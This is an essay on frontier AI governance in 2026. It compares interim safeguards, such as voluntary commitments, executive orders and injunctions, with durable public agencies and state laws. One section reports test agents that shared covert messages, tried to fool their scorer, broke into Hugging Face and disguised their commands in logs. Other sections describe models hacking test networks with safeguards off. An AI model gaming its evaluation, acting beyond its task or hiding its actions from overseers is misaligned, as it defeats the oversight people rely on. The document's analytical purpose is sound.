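# Interim safeguards and lasting public institutions in the governance of advanced AI

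## Why advanced AI is being governed after its capabilities have arrived

Frontier AI consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models learn from very large amounts of text, code and images, and a single one can write software, answer questions or analyse a contract. Companies that train them are called frontier developers. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, according to *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Chinese companies compete mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines.

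Developers now often run their models as agents, which take a goal and some tools, such as a command line, and work through a long series of steps without a person approving each one. Agents can do many kinds of office and engineering work, but governments have measured their hacking most closely. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government ministry, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish alone, measured by roughly how long a skilled person would need. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports its February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended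 company network. The institute found that it completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

Several kinds of instrument restrain or could restrain frontier developers. One is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that the law doesn't require a company to make or keep. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish their findings with only limited redactions.

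A safety framework is a developer's own document describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two risk levels, "High" and the more severe "Critical". Fortune (2026) reported that a "High" rating should trigger tighter security, safeguards against misuse after release, and protection against unpredictable or deceptive behaviour by the model when OpenAI's own researchers use it heavily. In hacking, OpenAI applies the "Critical" rating to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

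A government testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, is a public office that measures what models can do. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). A testing body's legal standing determines what it may demand of a company. A statute binds developers whether or not they agree to it, and some American states have passed statutes for frontier AI. An international agreement is a promise between governments, and can be anything from a joint declaration to a treaty with inspectors.

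Federal governance of advanced AI in the United States was still limited in September 2026. The White House ran a voluntary process for testing advanced models for cyber risks but had disclosed little about it, as the Council on Foreign Relations complained.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

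On 8 July OpenAI began testing models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to have no access to the internet or to other agents. To learn what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High", played a smaller part.

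Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, the server that supplied the sandboxes with software packages. About 1,200 agents did this, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

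Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the flags. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. Fooling the scorer became the agents' main shared project. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, but went ahead. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

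OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognize the significance of this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert the day before. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the research model and delayed some training runs.

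The investigators took no payment and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flag in the text. Their account of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July is therefore fairly reliable. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so the public has to rely mainly on what the company says about those.

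*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Newer models have not clearly behaved better. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's next model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Every action in that study took place in simulation, and the testers had turned off the filters meant to block such activity.

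The model mainly responsible was not a product, so a rule that applies when a company releases a model would have applied too late or not at all. The safety framework left the judgement to OpenAI, and AI safety experts told Fortune that the company might already have passed its own "Critical" line without saying so.

### The UK network test

OpenAI did apply the "Critical" rating to a different model, Astra, that September. Astra was the first model to receive the rating, which the company said called for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, according to OODA Loop. In December a government body published evidence that supported the same conclusion.

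After April, the AI Security Institute began building harder practice networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute made it with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for the model to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nevertheless broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by the newer model cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold for much longer.

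The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) is right to warn that the result does not mean a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company's network.

But if the model can do this with its safeguards off, the safeguards are what keep the ability out of the wrong hands, and a company designs, runs and can change them. They are also imperfect. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI also uses monitoring.

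According to Constantin, the government's institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the public had access to it. The results came out on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

### Where rules can still come first

At least two AI models can already break into a company network by themselves, and one company has them on its servers. It is therefore too late to have rules in place before anyone can build such a model, which is the usual hope for a dangerous technology. Governments can still decide who may use the models, how securely the company must guard them, what monitoring it must run and whether it may train a stronger one. They can also push everyone else to repair their networks. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their defences.

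Open-weight models make the problem more pressing, because monitoring and user limits work only while a company controls access. In 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by six to ten months. The AI Security Institute has since found a narrower gap, which The Decoder put at about four months. The institute cautions that its finding does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, but OpenAI expects open-weight models to soon reach abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

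Some of the harm has also begun, though it is milder than the test results might suggest. As late as September, British officials were warning about AI-driven attacks, but the attacks themselves had not risen comparably. By 24 November, the National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" since September, which it linked partly to cheap open models and illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. So far, AI seems to be making ordinary attacks faster and cheaper.

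Rules could still come before other capabilities that have not arrived, or at least have not been shown in public. Nobody has publicly shown a freely downloadable model that is as good at hacking as Astra. The AI Security Institute regards the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare, which makes sense only if defenders use it. Nobody has publicly shown a model beating a well-protected network while a security team fights back either, since Zero Energy had no such team.

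A less obvious example comes from the July transcripts, in which the agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised a command as something else, always on a small scale, but by 13 July they had found no way to rewrite a transcript after the fact. Investigators could reconstruct the incident largely because those records survived. On this evidence, a rule requiring developers to keep such logs where no agent can reach them would still precede the capability it guards against, though that might not be true for long.

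People outside an AI company cannot easily tell which capabilities already exist. OpenAI began training its research models in May and June, and the public learned what one of them could do on 21 July. A company may already be testing a model with an ability that legislators think is years away. However, nearly all of the evidence here concerns hacking, where a test has a clear pass mark, and it does not show that every other danger has reached the same stage.

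According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed on 12 September 2026 that the industry needs to slow, or "pace", development so that oversight and security can keep up. The White House answered that slowing down would give China an advantage.

Two questions remain. The first is whether governance should go ahead with the capabilities already in use and the knowledge incomplete, or wait, or follow a halt. The second is how, if it goes ahead, governments and companies should divide their effort between interim safeguards and lasting institutions. They adopt interim safeguards expecting something else to replace them. Lasting institutions are public bodies and rules with the legal authority, funding and staff to survive a change of government.

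## What makes a safeguard interim

The expectation that something else will replace an interim safeguard is hard to check, because several parties usually adopt a measure together and they may not all expect the same thing. The wording of the measure is easier to check. Four features make a measure interim:

- a stated end, meaning a date or event at which the measure stops applying
- a named successor, such as a statute, a regulation, a technical standard or a court judgment
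- a trigger, meaning an observable condition that sets off the change
- someone responsible for making the change, ideally by a deadline

Many measures have some of these features and lack others. A measure can have an end but no trigger, or the reverse. For example, a government might require companies to report dangerous test results until 31 December 2028, but include nothing in the rule that starts work on a replacement. Or it might tell an agency to start writing permanent rules as soon as any model passes a certain hacking test, but set no end date for the reporting rule, which could then stay in force for years while the agency works.

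The successor matters most, because a measure that ends without one is temporary rather than interim. In 1994 the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic "assault weapons", with a sunset clause that would end the ban after ten years unless legislators renewed it. The ban expired in 2004, and no federal law replaced it. The trigger and the responsible person mainly affect whether a successor arrives.

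### Voluntary, weak and experimental measures

It is easy to confuse "interim" with "voluntary", because so many of the stopgaps for frontier AI have been company promises. But whether a measure is voluntary has no bearing on how long it will last. All four combinations exist:

| | Temporary | Open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | The July 2023 White House commitments; the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can rely on until formal technical standards exist | The September 2026 White House accord; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
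| Binding | A court's temporary injunction; a law with a sunset clause | The federal law against computer hacking |

Voluntary promises can also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that publicly promises a safety test and then skips it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that the commission was already busy with rulemaking and enforcement when the first White House commitments came out.

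A safeguard's strength also doesn't determine whether it is interim. A court order halting a company's research would restrain the company far more than any promise it has made, but the order could end within months, while a vague pledge can stand for decades.

The designers of an experimental measure want to find out whether it works, and they will probably keep it if it does. An interim measure should end even if it works well. If a government audited three companies for two years to decide whether to audit all of them, the audits would be an experiment. They would be interim if the government planned to stop them once a new inspectorate opened. A government could do both at once by auditing the companies until the inspectorate opened and using the results to design it.

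### Three White House documents

The Biden administration announced a set of company commitments in July 2023. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in June 2026, and in September 2026 signed an accord with six company leaders. On their wording alone, the three documents score as follows:

| Document | Stated end | Named successor | Trigger | Someone responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
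| July 2023 commitments | Yes, an event but no date | Partly: regulations of a general kind | Yes, though vague: those regulations coming into force | Partly: the administration promised to seek new law but set no deadline |
| June 2026 executive order | No | No | No | No |
| September 2026 accord | No | Partly: possible "laws or regulations" | No | No |

### The July 2023 commitments

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight promises made by seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to have experts attack their models in search of dangerous abilities and flaws ("red-teaming") for every major public release. They also agreed to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to publish reports on what new models can and can't do. Promises about particular models applied only to models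 more powerful than the best then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The companies intended their promises "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In its introduction, the White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Eight more companies joined that September, agreeing to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which has the same clause on duration. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the promises as "an important bridge to government action" and mentioned an executive order in preparation.

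This document is about as clearly interim as a voluntary one gets, but the companies only "intend" to keep their promises until regulations arrive, and it is unclear which regulations would count. The eight promises range from red-teaming to building AI that helps with climate change and cancer detection, and no single regulation is likely to cover them all. Several American states have since passed frontier AI statutes that overlap with some of the promises. A company could argue that those statutes release it, while a critic could argue that only federal rules would, and nobody has the authority under the document to decide.

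No one had a firm duty to produce the successor either. The administration said only that it intended to keep taking executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed the promised executive order in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. But Trump repealed many of Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office in January 2025, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, and that order was among them.

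On a plain reading, the 2023 promises are still in effect, because no federal regulation covering the same issues has come into force. Five of the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord had already made these promises, Nvidia in the second round and the other four in the first. The duration clause could extend the promises until such a regulation replaced them, but it couldn't bring one about.

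### The June 2026 executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creates a way for developers to show the government their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

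The order provides for government access to a model "up to" 30 days before its limited release to trusted partners. Some accounts, including *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, wrongly place the 30 days before the model's public release. Because "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, a company that gave the government a single day would be within the terms.

Companies can decline to take part. In Section 3(c), Trump also ruled out using the section to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, but officials can't use the section to make the voluntary scheme compulsory, which would have been the simplest way for it to become permanent.

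Trump's order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design the framework and the hacking test, but it set no end date for the scheme and gave nobody the job of replacing it. The officials must "develop and maintain" the test, which sounds like ongoing work.

Yet people in and around the government seem to have treated the order as a stopgap. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described it as a way to put off a decision while the White House considered new rules. More than a week earlier, Trump had cancelled a version with stricter requirements, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. That draft would have required companies to give access 90 days ahead, according to two officials cited in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. They said senior aides had persuaded Trump that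 the administration couldn't delay a framework indefinitely. People may well expect something firmer to follow, but nobody can hold the administration to that because it isn't in the order's text.

The order's score of zero does not cover the framework that officials built under it, which might contain an end date or a review clause. The framework was still confidential on 9 September 2026, when a coalition asked the administration to release it in a letter to Trump, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

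Any later president could cancel the order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed the June order, complained to the Associated Press that the administration was redoing work that it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year. Being easy to cancel makes an order fragile, but not necessarily interim. Biden's order had no planned end, and no replacement was ready when Trump cancelled it.

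### The September 2026 accord

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI (SpaceX's AI division) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

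Each company agreed to set up four layers of control and audit, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
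2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because its controls also apply during training. The 2023 red-teaming promise covered major public releases, so it would not have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The accord is otherwise thin. It names no auditors, as the trade publication Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

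One sentence near the end of the accord bears on whether it is interim: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This hints that the accord's promises could become binding law, but leaves open whether and when. It doesn't assign anyone to draft the law or decide when it is needed.

The next sentence in the accord matters more, though it has had less attention. In it, the signatories committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". The 2023 promises were due to end when regulation arrived, but the accord has no such end point. If Congress codified the four layers, the companies would have a legal duty to keep doing what they had already agreed to do. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, which suggests that they expect the arrangement to last.

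The people involved described the accord differently. Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "self-policing", and his AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took the mention of laws as leaving room for tougher federal rules if they prove necessary.

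Other readers took the accord as a settled choice. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concluded that the United States would "stick to a self-regulatory framework". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a generally favourable analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw a path towards a standard for self-regulation. The accord's wording supports their reading better than Amodei's because it doesn't commit anyone to a second step, though Amodei may turn out to be right about what happens next.

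### Court injunctions

Injunctions are a hard case for the definition because they are binding but can also be temporary. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can punish a party that disobeys. In Florida, a "temporary injunction" applies during a lawsuit. The party asking for one generally must show that it will probably win the case and that waiting for the judgment would cause harm that no later remedy could repair.

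Such an order has all four features, which none of the three White House documents does. It lasts until the final judgment at the latest, the judgment replaces it, the court's decision triggers the change, and a judge is responsible for deciding.

A temporary injunction fits the definition of an interim safeguard, but its purpose is to prevent harm while a court decides a case, not to serve as an early version of a lasting rule. The judge may make the order permanent, or may find for the defendant and lift it, leaving nothing in its place. The 2023 commitments were at least supposed to give way to rules that did a similar job. An injunction also generally binds only the parties to the case, so an order against one developer would leave its competitors free to carry on.

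Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested an emergency order against OpenAI on 28 September 2026. He filed the request with the state's 10th Judicial Circuit Court in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The request followed a lawsuit that summer over a mass shooting allegedly connected to ChatGPT (Bonifacic, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026). As summarised in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. The order would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

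*Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) describes a pause until additional safety measures are in place. On those terms, OpenAI could end the pause before the case was over by convincing the judge that its safety measures were good enough. The judge would then be doing much of the work of a safety regulator without a regulator's technical staff.

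In the second case, filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If the nonprofits won a halt in the final judgment, it would stay in force until a court changed or lifted it, so it would not be interim.

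Neither case appears to have stopped any development by early December 2026, when the California suit was about three weeks old. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after Florida asked for its injunction.

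## What makes a public institution last

Replacing an interim safeguard with a public body achieves little if the next government abolishes the body. But people who ask for lasting institutions usually want more than survival. They want some mix of four properties:

- durability, meaning that the institution outlives the government that created it
- independence, meaning that it can displease both the government and the industry
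- capacity, meaning staff, money and access to the models
- effectiveness, meaning that it lowers the risk

A public agency can last without being effective. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed. Replacement agencies did no better than the ones they replaced. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies that attracted a lot of media attention.

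Durable agencies can also lack capacity. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was created by statute and draws its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all work, though the bureau still existed in law.

Independence can shorten an agency's life. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, part of the US Department of Agriculture, angered members of Congress with its predictions of cotton prices and upset southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it. Courts are also independent, but they have little technical capacity.

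Temporary bodies can be effective. Congress set up the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to deal with failed savings banks, and the corporation sold most of their assets before it closed in 1995.

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that durability and effectiveness conflict from the day an agency is designed, and concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, a set of graduate students' notes on Moe's chapter, summarizes his reasoning. The interest groups that win a new agency know they may soon lose power, so they protect it with detailed legislation, career professionals and few political appointees, even where this makes the agency rigid. They usually also have to compromise with opponents, who want rights of appeal, chances to delay and ways for politicians to interfere.

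A detailed rule that a hostile official can't bend is also rigid, and AI makes this rigidity worse because the rule may be out of date within a year. California's frontier AI law shows one way of handling this. It defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used in training and requires a state department to advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definition, though the definition changes only if legislators act.

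### How often the United States abolishes agencies

Political scientists long believed that government agencies almost never end. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of the 421 US agencies he studied had ended. But his sample included only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so it missed any that opened and closed between those years.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the federal government's manual to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. Of 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997, although the article prints the percentage as 62%.

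Many of these endings were reorganisations. Governments give up organisations much more readily than functions. Lewis didn't count an agency as terminated if the government had only renamed it or moved it whole to another department. He did count one that changed its name, location and functions together, even if most of its staff carried on elsewhere. The creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration, for instance, counts as four terminations because it replaced four smaller narcotics agencies, even though supporters of drug enforcement got a stronger agency.

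Lewis then used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate what affects an agency's "hazard rate", the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The model lets the underlying risk vary with the agency's age and estimates how much each circumstance multiplies it. Agencies created by statute had roughly half the risk of those created by executive action (a coefficient of −0.73, or a hazard ratio of about 0.48). A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk by about 67%. One-party control of Congress and the White House roughly doubled it. The risk was greatest after a complete swing from one party's control to the other's, which more than tripled it.

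Congress can also shield an agency from the president. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested five ways of doing so:

- creating the agency by statute
- exempting it from the president's power to reorganise the government
- exempting it from the White House's usual budget review
- giving its leaders fixed terms
- limiting how many of them may come from one party

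Agencies with each of these features lasted longer, although the evidence for fixed terms was weak. Agencies created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive 50 years than those created by executive action. Other things equal, a regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 25% for other agencies. A board or commission without fixed terms or party balance was less durable than an ordinary agency with a single head, so putting a committee in charge of AI would not by itself make the institution more durable.

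Lewis's explanation is that the political centre of Congress moves more slowly than the presidency. A shielded agency stays closer to the wishes of Congress, which therefore has less reason to abolish it. He assumed this link because nobody had a measure of policy that worked across all agencies.

The figures also stop in 1997, and fixed terms now protect less than they did. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of the Federal Trade Commission, the National Labor Relations Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission before their terms ended. Even before that, fixed terms did not delay presidential control for long. Lewis cites research finding that presidents gained control of the labour board through appointments in about two years on average.

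### Money, supporters and the cost of repeal

A statute is harder to undo than an order because repeal needs both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. Abolishing an agency is also irreversible, and replacing it is expensive, as Carpenter and Lewis (2004) point out in *Political Learning from Rare Events*. Surprisingly, they found that tight budgets made termination less likely.

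Opponents who can't repeal a law can cut the budget of the agency that enforces it. An agency that depends on yearly appropriations has to defend its funding every year, while multi-year funding or mandatory company fees can keep it running through a hostile budget. Lewis's result on budget review supports this only indirectly, since it concerns who reviews an agency's request, not how long the funding lasts.

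Laws can also create their own defenders. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, a review of research on "policy feedback", Pierson (1993) described how pensions for American Civil War veterans encouraged them to organise and demand better ones. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join and made the unions stronger. But policies also create opponents. When Congress passed regulations covering many industries at once in the early 1970s, executives from those industries discovered common interests and built stronger lobbying organisations. Pierson warned that these cases were only illustrations and that nobody knew how common the effects were.

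AI safety rules are especially hard to sustain because their main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. The people it would have harmed will never know they were spared, while the few rich companies that bear the costs know how much they are paying.

Eric Patashnik studied reforms with similar politics, which served the general public and had no powerful interest group behind them (Kelman, 2008, *How to sustain reforms*). In *Reforms at Risk*, he argues that the ones that last destroy the existing "policy subsystem", the circle of officials, legislators and lobbyists that runs an area, and rearrange the politics around it. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the board that had controlled fares and routes closed in 1985. By then airlines had rebuilt their networks around the new rules. By contrast, when Congress removed many tax breaks in 1986, it left lobbyists free to ask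 for more, and it has since granted many new ones.

The airline reform lasted partly because an agency was abolished, so counting surviving agencies can be a misleading way to judge whether reforms last. Patashnik's argument suggests that a rule for frontier AI is more likely to last if it changes how companies do business. A company that has built its release schedule, insurance and customer contracts around an outside audit has less to gain from repeal of the audit requirement.

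### Biden's order and the testing bodies

Biden's October 2023 executive order was the main federal measure on frontier AI. It required companies to tell the government about their training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, their protections for those models, and their safety test results. In September 2024 the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield wrote that Washington, Beijing, London and Brussels had all made regulating frontier AI official policy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that the new structures would themselves create pressure to close loopholes, and he outlined next steps such as government approval before large training runs.

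Trump revoked the order four months later, when it was less than fifteen months old. Lewis's findings concern agencies, not orders, but they would have suggested that the order was unlikely to last. Biden had acted without Congress, and the new president came from the other party, which now also controlled Congress. The order also had no obvious beneficiaries who would fight for it. Belfield was describing something like policy feedback, which would have needed more time to develop.

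Parts of the order survived elsewhere. California and Illinois both put the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations into their statutes, and the federal government continued to test models. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023. In June 2025 it renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which major developers let CAISI test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

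Under Lewis's rule, CAISI's change from institute to center would not count as a termination, because the office stayed inside NIST. It also kept much of its capacity, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects its expertise to matter in the reviews under Trump's June 2026 order. But that order assigned the design of the hacking test to other agencies. CAISI's survival is weak evidence of its independence, because a cabinet secretary could change its name and mission without asking Congress. Members of Congress have proposed giving it a statutory basis.

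A Conservative government launched the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour won the election the following July, kept the institute, and renamed it in February 2025. No act of Parliament created it. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and relies on companies' agreement for early access to their models. By contrast, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access.

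A statute would protect the British institute less than it would protect CAISI. Lewis cites work by Moe and Michael Caldwell on why formal structures bind less in two-party parliamentary systems. A new government with a majority can usually repeal what the last one passed, so politicians protect a policy in other ways, such as spreading its benefits widely and organising the people who use it. On that view, the institute's best protection is that the National Cyber Security Centre, foreign governments and the companies find its tests useful.

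There is still a good case for a British statute, more to give the institute power than to help it survive. The institute has a lot of capacity, as the Zero Energy test showed, but it can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Its independence is also uncertain. It has published results that embarrass AI companies, but it needs their consent and so has a reason not to go too far. The 2024 election was not a hard test of its durability, because both main parties wanted the institute.

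### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

States have gone further than the federal government in writing duties into law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, which several companies had already been doing voluntarily.

The comparison below draws on the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's reporting deadline and start date come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

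| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
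| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

In California and Illinois, a developer must also warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both states require large developers to send officials regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement would cover models like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

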